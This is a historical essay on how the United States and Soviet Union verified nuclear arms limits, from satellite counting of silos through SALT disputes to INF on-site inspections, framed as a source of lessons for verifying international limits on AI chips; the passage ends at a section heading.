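# Inspecting missile silos to verify nuclear arms limits, and what it offers for verifying limits on AI

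## What a silo inspection has to establish

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. The United States and Russia arm their ICBMs with nuclear warheads and keep many of the missiles in silos, underground shafts with heavy doors, where they can stand ready for years. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited these missiles and their other long-range nuclear weapons through a series of agreements. The last, the 2010 New START treaty, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *The Aftermath*.

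Neither government would take the other's word for what was in its silos. At first each relied on its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. From the 1990s each also sent inspectors to the other's missile bases. Proposals for states to agree limits on AI raise a related problem, since each state would need to check the others' specialised chips rather than their missiles.

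### From the door to the engines

The American Minuteman III is a convenient example because so much about it is public. The Air Force keeps 400 of them across three bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Russian silos differ in detail, and some hold much larger missiles, but verifiers face the same difficulties at both.

The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* describes one silo, Delta-09 in South Dakota. A door of reinforced concrete three and a half feet thick closes the shaft at ground level. The Park Service puts its weight at more than ninety tons; Air Force Global Strike Command (2014) gave 110 in the caption to a photograph of a silo being demolished in Montana. The door slides sideways on steel tracks. In a launch, a piston driven by explosive gas flings it aside. To remove the missile or one of its major parts, a crew opens the door with a hydraulic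 pusher. For routine work the door stays shut, and the crew climbs down through a separate hatch built like a vault door.

A steel-lined concrete tube extends about eighty feet down from the door. A two-level equipment room wraps around its upper part and holds the electronics, the batteries and the machinery that opens the door. A six-inch gap, the "rattle space", separates the room from the tube so that the two can move independently. The missile sits on a steel ring that hangs from three cables, which pass over pulleys to large coil springs at the base of the silo. A two-inch steel plate on the floor deflects the exhaust.

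The U.S. Air Force's *LGM-30G Minuteman III* fact sheet lists the missile's weight as about 36 tonnes and its diameter as 5.5 feet. Most of the missile consists of three stacked solid-fuel motors that burn in turn. Above them are the guidance equipment and a small manoeuvring stage. The front section, at the top, matters most to an inspector. It holds the reentry vehicles, which are cones with heat shields that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. A shroud covers them until the missile drops it about two minutes into flight.

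A Minuteman III can carry up to three reentry vehicles. After the last motor stops, the manoeuvring stage moves between release points and releases the vehicles one at a time, each on its own path. Engineers call this arrangement MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. The same missile can also fly with a single reentry vehicle, and while the shroud is on, an observer cannot see whether it carries one or three.

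### Silos, missiles, warheads

Someone checking a limit on silo-based missiles has to find out how many silos exist, whether each one holds a missile, and how many warheads that missile carries. New START's three numerical limits followed much the same division, though they also covered submarines and bombers. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the counting rules. A new silo began to count when its builders first installed and closed the door, and it counted towards a ceiling of 800 launchers and heavy bombers whether or not it held a missile. A silo with a missile inside was "deployed", and its missile counted towards a ceiling of 700. Each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead towards a ceiling of 1,550. If a crew lifted the missile out, even for maintenance, both silo and missile became "non-deployed", and the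 owner had five days to notify the other side.

Satellites are good at counting silos. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University judged that observation satellites were best suited to checking quantities. Analysts could see new silos under construction and missiles on their way to them, and the best cameras of the day could pick out objects of about a foot or less from a hundred miles up. Milburn and Watman supported this judgement with a calculation about hidden weapons programmes. A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair chance of noticing each stage except research. If that chance were only one half at each of the other four stages, the programme would escape notice altogether with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. This calculation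 treats the stages as independent, which may understate the risk, since a state that can hide a factory may also be good at hiding tests. The conclusion still holds for silos, because a silo is a large excavation that never moves and analysts can photograph it repeatedly.

Finding out whether a silo holds a missile is harder. A satellite may pass over while a crew is loading or removing one, but the rest of the time the door hides the shaft, and analysts have to reason from whatever they happened to see. Knowing when to look helps. Brookings' *New START and U.S. National Security* explained that the treaty required notices when, for instance, a missile left its factory or moved to a test range, and that these notices let the United States direct its satellites to the right place.

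Satellites show almost nothing about the number of warheads, because the silo door covers the missile and a shroud still covers the warheads when the door is open. Radars and other sensors can count how many cones a type of missile releases in a test flight, which indicates the most that type can carry, but they cannot show how many sit on a particular missile today. Milburn and Watman's calculation doesn't help either, because adding cones to an existing missile requires no new design, factory or silo. A satellite image of the work would show an open door with service vehicles beside it, which usually means maintenance. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements of the 1970s counted launchers rather than warheads because nobody could verify warhead numbers without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused.

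Mobile missiles, which travel on trucks or trains, are harder to verify on the first two points. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* recounts that in the 1980s American analysts doubted they could count Soviet mobile missiles, and feared that extra ones might be hidden, ready to reload launchers during a war. The START treaty of 1991 therefore required special measures for mobile missiles: a permanent watch at the factory gate, serial numbers, and notices when missiles moved between bases or went out on exercise. A silo can't move, so an inspector who picks one from a list can be sure of finding it. But the front section of a silo-based missile is no easier to inspect, because a shroud hides as much there as on a mobile missile.

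### Why warheads can multiply quickly

Uploading a missile means adding warheads to one that carries fewer than it can hold. Every American ICBM on duty in early 2026 carried one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that about half of the 400 missiles used a type of reentry vehicle that could fit three to a missile. Adding two warheads to each of those 200 missiles would add 400 in total, doubling the number of warheads on American ICBMs without any new missiles or silos. The Federation estimated that Russia could also add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs, equal to about a quarter of a 1,550-warhead ceiling.

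The speed of an upload would depend on the weapon. The Federation expected a full upload of the American ICBMs to take a great deal of labour and time, and an upload of the submarines to take many months, since each boat would have to return to port. Bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks. So the danger is a change over months or a few years, and a country could hardly build new missiles and silos that fast.

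Planners worry about a state loading stored warheads onto its missiles for two reasons. First, each missile could then hit more targets, which can include the other side's silos. Second, the preparation is legal. New START limited empty launchers to restrain "breakout", a rapid move beyond the treaty's ceilings, but it did not limit warheads in storage, so a state could comply in full until the day it began loading them.

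In hearings recorded in *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (2010), James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, described the US ability to load stored warheads onto missiles as a hedge against technical failure or a serious worsening of international relations. The report also notes that Russian commentators were sensitive about this ability, and acknowledges that Russia might respond by building up its own. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the senators that when planners cannot see the other side's numbers, "we have to guess". They may then leave the country exposed by guessing too low, or pay for weapons it does not need by guessing too high.

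### Collecting facts and judging compliance

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting facts, by satellite, by inspection or from the data that the two sides exchange. Verification is the wider process of deciding whether the other country is complying. The Congressional Research Service divides verification into five parts: the treaty's language, which defines what is allowed; monitoring; analysis, which interprets the raw data; evaluation, which compares the findings with the treaty; and resolution, which is how a government responds to a suspected breach. It describes evaluation as more a political process than a technical one.

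Suppose an inspector finds two reentry vehicles on a missile for which the owner declared one. The monitoring result is only the count, two. The discrepancy might be a clerical mistake, a late update to the database, or part of a secret build-up. Officials at home ask the owner about it, weigh the answer with the other evidence, and decide which explanation is most likely and whether it matters.

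Since no system catches every violation, the United States needed a standard for how much detection was enough. In the 1970s it called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too weak. It believed that the Soviet Union also broke rules in ways that brought no military gain, and that ignoring these violations was politically damaging. Its replacement, "effective verification", was supposed to cover these lesser violations too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two standards were much alike in practice, especially when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Paul Nitze, the Reagan-era negotiator whose definition senators still used in 2010, wanted assurance that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant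 way", the United States would find out early enough to deny it the benefit.

Much depends on what counts as "significant". One extra warhead on a force of 1,550 would make no military difference, while 400 might. People disagree about where to draw the line, and their opinions are seldom neutral. Frank Blackaby, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, remarked in his preface to Allan Krass's *Verification* (1985) that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. Still, the standard makes an inspector's job more manageable, because inspections have to make it unlikely that hundreds of extra warheads could be deployed unnoticed, but don't have to find every one.

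The standard also requires the ability to respond to a violation, which no inspector can supply. Paula DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau, argued in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that an agreement is effectively verifiable only if remedies exist that could reverse the damage of a violation in time. Many American critics of the Cold War treaties had objected mainly because they expected the United States to detect Soviet cheating and then do nothing.

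The U.S. Senate report found a different gap in Nitze's definition, which leaves out deterrence. The best verification persuades a government not to cheat, because the likely gain is small compared with the risk of exposure. Milburn and Watman had already included deterrence in their 1979 test, under which verification was adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. By that test, an inspection that finds nothing may have deterred cheating, but this is hard to prove because it would also find nothing if the government had never meant to cheat.

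### Showing enough and no more

No military would willingly let inspectors count warheads in the most obvious way, by opening the silo, taking off the shroud and looking. The designers of the American reentry vehicle chose its contours and materials partly to make it hard to see on radar, so a close view of the bare cone would help anyone who wanted to build a defence against it. The front section also carries penetration aids, such as dispensers of radar-confusing chaff, which are secret for the same reason. Farther down, a view of the springs, the rattle space and the thickness of the concrete would help an attacker estimate how near a nuclear explosion must be to destroy the missile.

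Each side therefore wanted strict checks on its rival and light ones on itself. In START, for example, according to the U.S. Senate report, the American Joint Staff preferred to cover sea-launched cruise missiles in a political arrangement outside the treaty to escape verification, and in return the United States accepted similar treatment for the Soviet Backfire bomber. When New START came before the Senate, some critics complained that the United States would learn too little about Russian forces, and others that Russia would learn too much about American ones.

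A narrow definition of what an inspector needs to know made a bargain possible. Milburn and Watman called this principle relevance. Verification requires only the facts that bear on a treaty's limits, whereas military intelligence seeks everything about an enemy missile. New START applied the principle to warheads. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that "warhead" is a unit of account in the treaty, and every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counts as one, even if it holds a conventional explosive. Inspectors therefore need only count the reentry vehicles, which the host can keep covered. They do not have to establish that a vehicle is nuclear or how the bomb inside it works. They may use a radiation detector only if the host declares that an object on the front section is not nuclear and so should not count, and they use it to check that declaration.

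## Counting silos from space while inspection was refused, 1946–1986

For most of the Cold War no such bargain was possible, because the Soviet Union would not let foreign inspectors onto its military sites. The disagreement began in June 1946 with the first proposal to control nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would own or supervise every dangerous nuclear activity and send inspectors into every country. The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, would give them up once the authority was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. The talks failed because each government was asking the other to take the first risk.

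The Soviet Union also had more to lose from inspection than the United States did. Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and congressional hearings, but American officials had no such sources on Soviet bases. Sidney Graybeal, who studied foreign missiles at the CIA before he became an arms negotiator, testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the Soviets treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it. He said American officials had learned this at a 1958 conference on surprise attack.

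At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, called this espionage. The charge had some substance, since the flights would have been a leading source of data for American target planners, as Allan Krass points out in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book. The United States photographed Soviet territory anyway, from high-flying U-2 aircraft, until Soviet forces shot one down in 1960 on a route over ICBM installations.

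The same quarrel held up a ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 Moscow would accept two or three inspections a year on its soil, and Washington wanted seven. Later that year they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but did not ban underground tests. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union rejected it, saying it would require extensive inspections. Graybeal suspected this was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union was well behind in strategic weapons, and neither side liked to negotiate from weakness.

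### Photographs from orbit

American planners expected Moscow to object to photographic satellites as it had to aircraft, and at first it did. According to Krass, Washington prepared by advertising the peaceful uses of pictures from space, starting work on a weapon that could destroy Soviet satellites in retaliation, and, from 1961, refusing to admit publicly what its own satellites were doing. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1963 without explaining why. Krass thought the most likely reason was that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be for watching other countries as well as the United States. A state can also do little to stop a satellite from photographing it. It can attack the satellite, which is an act of aggression, or try to camouflage everything underneath.

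The official silence probably helped, since Soviet officials did not have to defend a practice that the United States did not acknowledge. But it lasted until 1978, when President Carter admitted that American satellites photographed the Soviet Union, and even then the intelligence agencies resisted publishing the pictures. The public therefore had to trust administrations' assurances that they could count Soviet silos.

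Satellites also changed what negotiators tried to limit. A missile can be hidden in a shed or a tunnel, so verifying a freeze on missiles required inspectors. A silo takes months to dig and can't be hidden this way. According to Graybeal, American planning shifted in about 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting their launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor from outside the country.

Milburn and Watman explained in their Mershon Center paper how the satellites worked. Moderately sharp pictures of very large areas showed analysts where something new was happening. A satellite in a lower orbit then took close-up photographs of those places and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. This took two kinds of satellite until June 1971, when the United States introduced Big Bird, which did both jobs. Cloud could spoil a picture, but only cloud that lasted a very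 long time could have hidden the building of a silo.

### What the 1972 agreement froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969. The American ICBM force had stood at 1,054 since 1967. During the talks, the Soviet force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department history. The United States led in warheads because it was fitting many of its existing missiles with several each. A freeze on silos would stop the Soviet growth but let the United States keep adding warheads.

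Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, one limiting missile defences and the other an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, which was to last five years. The Interim Agreement's text, reproduced in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, has eight short articles. Article I prohibits starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though builders could finish those already under way. Article II prohibits converting silos for light missiles, or for types deployed before 1964, into silos for modern heavy missiles.

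Neither side had to state how many silos it had. A protocol set ceilings for submarine launchers, but the United States could only estimate the level at which the Soviet silo force was frozen. White House aide James Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, passed on a Defense Department paper that put it at 1,618 land-based launchers, about 90 of them still under construction.

A freeze on the number of silos would have meant little if the owner could rebuild each of them for a much bigger missile. The two delegations therefore agreed that modernisation would not "significantly" increase a silo's dimensions, and that this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They left open whether the limit applied to one dimension or to all of them. The difference is large. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter:

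- 15 per cent deeper: 1.15, or 15 per cent more volume
- 15 per cent wider: 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32, or 32 per cent more volume
- 15 per cent deeper and wider: 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52, or 52 per cent more volume

SALT II, the treaty that followed in 1979, removed the ambiguity by limiting silo volume. Either side could enlarge a silo by up to 32 per cent in total, by deepening it, widening it or both.

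The agreement's fifth article protected the satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. The second promise did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, and both later used that exception to defend their conduct. The agreement did not define "national technical means". The Americans did not want to list their more sensitive sensors, and a partial list might have left the unlisted ones unprotected. American negotiators believed that the Soviets did not want to legitimise listening posts in countries on their borders.

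The agreement did not limit mobile missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet Union replied that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. The American delegation settled for stating that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

### The silo disputes

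In December 1972 the two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission, a small joint body to deal with doubts about compliance. From 1973 it met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Graybeal, its first American commissioner, valued the privacy because it let the two sides discuss an ambiguous photograph before outsiders declared a violation. By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions there and the Soviet Union at least five. Some were about missile-defence radars, but the most instructive were about silos.

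#### New Soviet silos

In early 1973 the United States detected new silos of an unfamiliar design at several Soviet launch sites. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the first article of an agreement less than a year old. Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev in Washington that June. The Soviets answered that the silos were launch control centres, hardened posts from which crews would fire missiles in other silos. Many American officials had already guessed this because the new silos were being built near older control posts, but nobody in Washington could confirm it.

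Building continued through 1974. American analysts came to accept the Soviet explanation, but began to worry that crews might one day strip out the control equipment and install missiles. According to its minutes, the National Security Council (1975) discussed the problem with President Ford on 5 March. William Colby, the director of the CIA, said that a conversion might take six months. If the Soviets built one such silo for every group of launchers, there would eventually be about 150, equal to 9 per cent of the force counted in 1972. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this an unlikely way to cheat, because the Soviets were also paying for tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics. Senator Henry Jackson, who was holding hearings on the agreement, wanted to know how anyone could prove that the silos would never become launchers, and Colby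 admitted that this was impossible.

The Americans asked the Soviets to destroy the old control posts or put a different kind of door on the new ones, but got little response. After more discussion in 1975 and 1976, the United States closed the case in early 1977 because the silos were in use as control centres. It had found the silos soon after work on them began, but needed about four years to satisfy itself about their purpose. Inspectors on site could have seen in an afternoon what the silos contained, though not what a crew might put there later.

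#### Shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union also objected to the shelters that American crews had been putting over Minuteman silos since 1962 to keep the weather off during construction work. The early ones covered 300 or 700 square feet. The Air Force brought in prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for a programme to strengthen the silos, which began around the time of the agreement. Between four and twelve shelters were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets protested in 1973, and again in the Commission in January 1975, that this was deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters were needed to let concrete cure and keep welds dry.

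In private, American officials were less comfortable. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told the National Security Council, "If we saw them doing it, all hell would break loose." General Brown offered to take the roofs off in daylight and good weather, for about $750,000. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, suggested letting Soviet inspectors look inside, but Kissinger preferred to "save on-site inspection for something more important".

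In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, but the Soviets said they still interfered with verification. The Soviets complained again in November 1978, adding that the shelters made it harder to tell which silos held single-warhead missiles and which held missiles with several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned placing shelters over silos if they impeded verification. The complaint took about six years to settle, and Graybeal considered it the only legitimate one the Soviets had made.

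The Soviets gave way on a similar point. In early 1977 American satellites photographed a large net over a test silo that crews were converting. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied, but later took the net down.

#### Destroying old silos

The agreement let each side replace old ICBM launchers with new submarine launchers, provided that it dismantled the old ones. Each side therefore needed to see that the other's old silos were out of use. Procedures drafted by the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) required the owner to remove the missile and equipment, then dismantle or destroy the door, its rails, the exhaust ducts, the launch tube and the structure at the top of the shaft. The owner had to finish this work within four months after the replacement submarine began sea trials. The silo had to stay open for six months before anyone could fill it with earth, which gave satellites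 time to photograph it. Rebuilding it had to take about as long as digging a new one, and the other side's satellites had to be able to detect the attempt.

By early 1976 the Soviets were supposed to have dismantled 51 launchers, but 41 were overdue. They admitted this before the Americans raised it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that they kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence findings, wrote that the work continued until October. The department acknowledged minor discrepancies at some sites afterwards, which may explain part of the difference between the two accounts.

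Senators spent much of the 1979 hearing on this case. Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking a procedure that existed to protect the agreement also breached the agreement itself. Graybeal replied that the procedures were legally binding and that the Soviets had clearly violated them, the only such case he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said that the agreement limited launchers that could fire, and that he had no evidence that the Soviets had ever exceeded that limit. Graybeal and McCrory were both right. The case shows why the distinction between monitoring and judging compliance matters, because nobody disputed the delay, only whether it breached the agreement.

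The Soviets applied the same standard to the United States. In 1975 they asked about 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers that the Air Force had abandoned by the end of 1966 and only partly dismantled. The Americans gave some details of the launchers' condition, the discussion lapsed that summer, and SALT II expressly excluded the launchers from its count.

#### A bigger missile in the same hole

The dispute over the SS-19 exposed a weakness in counting silos. The new Soviet missile had about 50 per cent more volume than the SS-11, the light missile it was replacing. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told the Council that the SS-19 could carry 7,000 pounds of payload, compared with 1,800 for the SS-11. Yet the Soviets had stayed within the limit on silo dimensions. They made room for the larger missile by deepening some shafts and using the space inside more efficiently.

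In 1972 the American delegation failed to get an agreed definition of a heavy missile, so it announced that it would treat any missile "significantly" larger than existing light ones as heavy. The Soviets never accepted this, and Kissinger told Ford that they were acting legally. Schlesinger said such one-sided declarations "make you feel good, but not much else." In April 1975 the Commission left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who defined a heavy missile by its launch weight and payload. They set the limit at the SS-19, which counted as the heaviest light missile.

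### Counting missiles by type

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, so none of these disputes was about them. But a missile with several independently aimed warheads, or MIRVs, was a far greater threat than the same missile with one. In late 1974 Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on the outline of a new treaty. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

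The two sides then had to work out how to tell which silos held MIRVed missiles. In early 1975 the Soviets said that existing satellites and sensors were adequate. The Americans were not satisfied, so they proposed counting rules and invited the Soviets to explain which features of their silos indicated MIRVed missiles. American silos posed the same problem, because the single-warhead Minuteman II and the MIRVed Minuteman III stood in similar ones. Kissinger saw one advantage in the relaxed Soviet position, which was that Moscow would not press Washington to prove which silos held which missile.

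The solution was to stop asking what each silo contained. The text of SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Its rule has two steps:

1. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried only one.
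2. If a type of launcher had ever contained or launched a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRVed launcher, apart from those for testing and training.

The evidence for the first step came from watching flight tests, and the evidence for the second came from photographs. Three Soviet ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, had flown both with one reentry vehicle and with several. All missiles of these types counted as MIRVed, as did every Minuteman III.

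The MIRVed launchers then counted toward three nested limits. Each side could have up to 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, 1,200 counting MIRVed missiles on submarines and aircraft as well, and 1,320 also counting bombers with long-range cruise missiles. When they signed, the Soviet Union declared 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and the United States declared 550.

#### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case was in Ukraine, in the missile fields around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The Soviet Union had single-warhead SS-11s and MIRVed SS-19s there, in silos that looked much alike from above. American analysts could not be sure which silos held which missile, or reliably detect whether a crew had replaced one with the other. The treaty resolved this by counting all ICBM launchers in the two areas under the MIRV ceilings.

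The treaty did not give the number of silos in the two areas, but invented figures show how the rule worked. If 40 of 100 silos held MIRVed missiles and 60 held single-warhead ones, a count of the actual contents would charge the Soviet Union with 40 MIRVed launchers. SALT II would charge it with all 100, leaving 720 places under the 820 ceiling for the rest of the country. The extra 60 would also count against each of the two larger ceilings. In exchange, the Soviets could put MIRVed missiles in those 60 silos at any time without breaking a MIRV ceiling, and the Americans would not have to detect the swap because they had already counted those silos as MIRVed.

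This rule was convenient for the verifier but burdensome for the owner. The Soviets could accept it because their declared total was 212 below the ceiling. To avoid repeating the problem, the two sides also agreed that launchers for MIRVed missiles built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect had to look different from other launchers on the outside. A silo being converted counted as MIRVed as soon as the purpose of the work was clear.

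The type rule still did not count warheads, so an SS-18 with ten and a Minuteman III with three each counted as one launcher toward the limit of 820. To limit the warheads on each missile, the treaty banned testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than it had already carried in a test, and set a maximum of ten for the one new type each side could introduce. The 820 launchers could therefore carry at most 8,200 warheads. START I later assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, which inspectors checked.

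Limiting launchers left another gap, because a country could still make spare missiles. SALT II prohibited storing surplus missiles at launch sites and developing ways to reload a launcher quickly. A missile in a distant warehouse was of little use without a silo to fire it from.

### Encrypted test data

Counting by type made flight tests the main evidence about what a missile could carry. During a test, a missile's instruments radio back telemetry (measurements such as the rate of fuel flow) so that engineers can see how it performed. American antennas on land, on ships and in orbit picked up Soviet telemetry, and analysts used it to work out a missile's range, launch weight and payload.

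SALT II allowed each side to introduce only one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5 per cent from those of a missile already tested, so verifying the limit required fairly exact figures. Radar could help measure a missile's size, but the weights were harder to measure without telemetry. Radars and other sensors could observe reentry vehicles directly, so counting them did not depend on telemetry.

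In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt its telemetry. According to SIPRI, it had learned through espionage how well American satellites could intercept it. Encryption is easy and, with a key used only once, unbreakable. Hiding a silo from a camera is much harder, which may be one reason the Soviets accepted photography and resisted eavesdropping. They also had a legitimate military motive, because the data that reveal a missile's payload also help to estimate its accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and American planners very much wanted to know.

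As a compromise, the negotiators let each side transmit its test data however it liked, including in code, but barred it from deliberately withholding data when that impeded verification of the treaty. The ban also covered other ways of withholding data, such as recording it on a tape inside the missile and collecting the tape after the flight. But nobody specified which measurements verification required.

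Graybeal defended the treaty's vagueness. He argued that listing the necessary measurements would have revealed what the Americans could intercept and let the Soviets encrypt everything else. A general rule left the United States free to challenge whatever it found suspicious. Krass thought that trying to both permit and forbid encryption had caused one of the most serious compliance disputes of the 1980s. Schlesinger had drawn a similar lesson from the SS-19 in 1975, when he told Ford that the United States needed to define exactly what it meant. Graybeal's argument is strongest where precise terms would expose an intelligence source. But a rule that depends on one side's judgement of what it needs to know can't settle a dispute between two sides that distrust each other, and the treaty's rule did not settle the one over encryption.

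### Charges of cheating

Accusations of Soviet cheating began soon after the first agreement and grew louder as SALT II approached. Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defence secretary, wrote that the Soviets had violated their treaties repeatedly and flagrantly. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Graybeal about this, he said that he knew of no violation of the SALT I agreements themselves and that Laird had stretched the facts considerably. Graybeal said the Soviets had certainly tested American resolve, but he doubted that they would sign an agreement they planned to break. Cheating, he argued, would delay their programmes, make their weapons less reliable if they could not test them properly, and always risk exposure. He thought their uncertainty about what American intelligence could see was one of the best deterrents.

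Critics found this kind of defence too lawyerly. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* listed the launch control silos among alleged Soviet violations, and warned that legalistic defences could be self-defeating if they paid too little attention to the politics of the negotiations. This criticism has some merit, because the SS-19 broke no rule that the Soviets had accepted, yet it defeated the Americans' purpose in seeking the limits. But on the narrower question of silos, the record supports Graybeal. The United States established one clear breach, the late dismantling of 41 old launchers, and none of the disputes in the Commission concerned a missile silo that the Soviets had built in secret.

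In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations, which included encrypting missile telemetry in ways that impeded verification of SALT II. Soviet negotiators had long maintained that verification should collect only what a treaty's terms required and should respect a state's right to keep military secrets. The treaty gave them some support because it allowed encryption in general. The American legal case was also weakened because the Senate had never approved the treaty. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter had asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never took the treaty up again.

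Both countries nevertheless kept to the terms of SALT II until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That May, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them, citing Soviet violations. In November the Air Force put cruise missiles on one more B-52 bomber, which took the American total past 1,320.

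## How inspectors were first admitted to missile bases, 1987–1991

In September 1986, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers onto its territory to check compliance with the Stockholm Document, an accord among 35 states. The accord covered military exercises rather than missiles. A state could send four inspectors to a large exercise, and the host could not refuse them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for Congress, American inspectors used this right in late August 1987 to watch 16,500 Soviet troops and 425 tanks.

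That December, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country would send inspectors to the other's missile bases to check that this happened.

### Gorbachev's change of policy

The dispute over these missiles began in 1977, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe while negotiating with the Soviet Union. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Soviet leaders refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983.

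Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history finished in 1993, describes how Gorbachev then gradually made concessions. He accepted the goal of zero missiles, offered to include shorter-range missiles, and dropped his demand that the United States give up its missile defence programme in return. On 23 April 1987 his negotiators in Geneva presented a draft treaty that provided for on-site inspection.

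Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, defended the change in his memoirs. He wrote that security had long been "a two-sided game of hide-and-seek" and that he had not heard a single complaint that inspections had compromised anyone's security. He was justifying his own policy, but his view was still a striking change from that of his predecessors, who had treated inspection as espionage for forty years.

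### Washington's retreat from inspection anywhere

While Moscow refused nearly all inspection, American officials could ask for the widest possible access without having to think hard about Soviet officers inspecting American bases under the same rules. Gorbachev's concessions made such inspections a real prospect.

On 24 August 1987, a month after Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban, the United States reduced its inspection demands. According to the Heritage Foundation, writing four days later, Washington had previously sought short-notice inspections at all facilities and had not ruled out challenge inspections on allied territory. In a challenge inspection, one side names a suspicious place and demands to see it. The United States now limited short-notice visits to a handful of declared sites, none of them in Europe, and dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of missile factories.

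Reciprocity probably explains much of this retreat. Harahan records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about Soviet inspectors on American bases, and that the five allies hosting American missiles wanted to know how intrusive the inspections would be. A technical argument also favoured asking for less, because a complete ban is easier to check than a partial one. Heritage still doubted that Moscow would accept meaningful inspection, but the treaty proved it wrong within four months.

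The final treaty allowed more than the August proposal but much less than inspection anywhere. Inspectors could visit almost any declared site at short notice, including sites in Europe, and could continuously watch the gates of one factory in each country. They had no right to enter undeclared sites. The demand for inspection anywhere continued for a while in discussions of the next treaty, on strategic weapons. In 1988 Paul Nitze, the former chief INF negotiator, and Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, told senators that that treaty might well need some form of "anytime, anywhere" inspection.

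### The On-Site Inspection Agency

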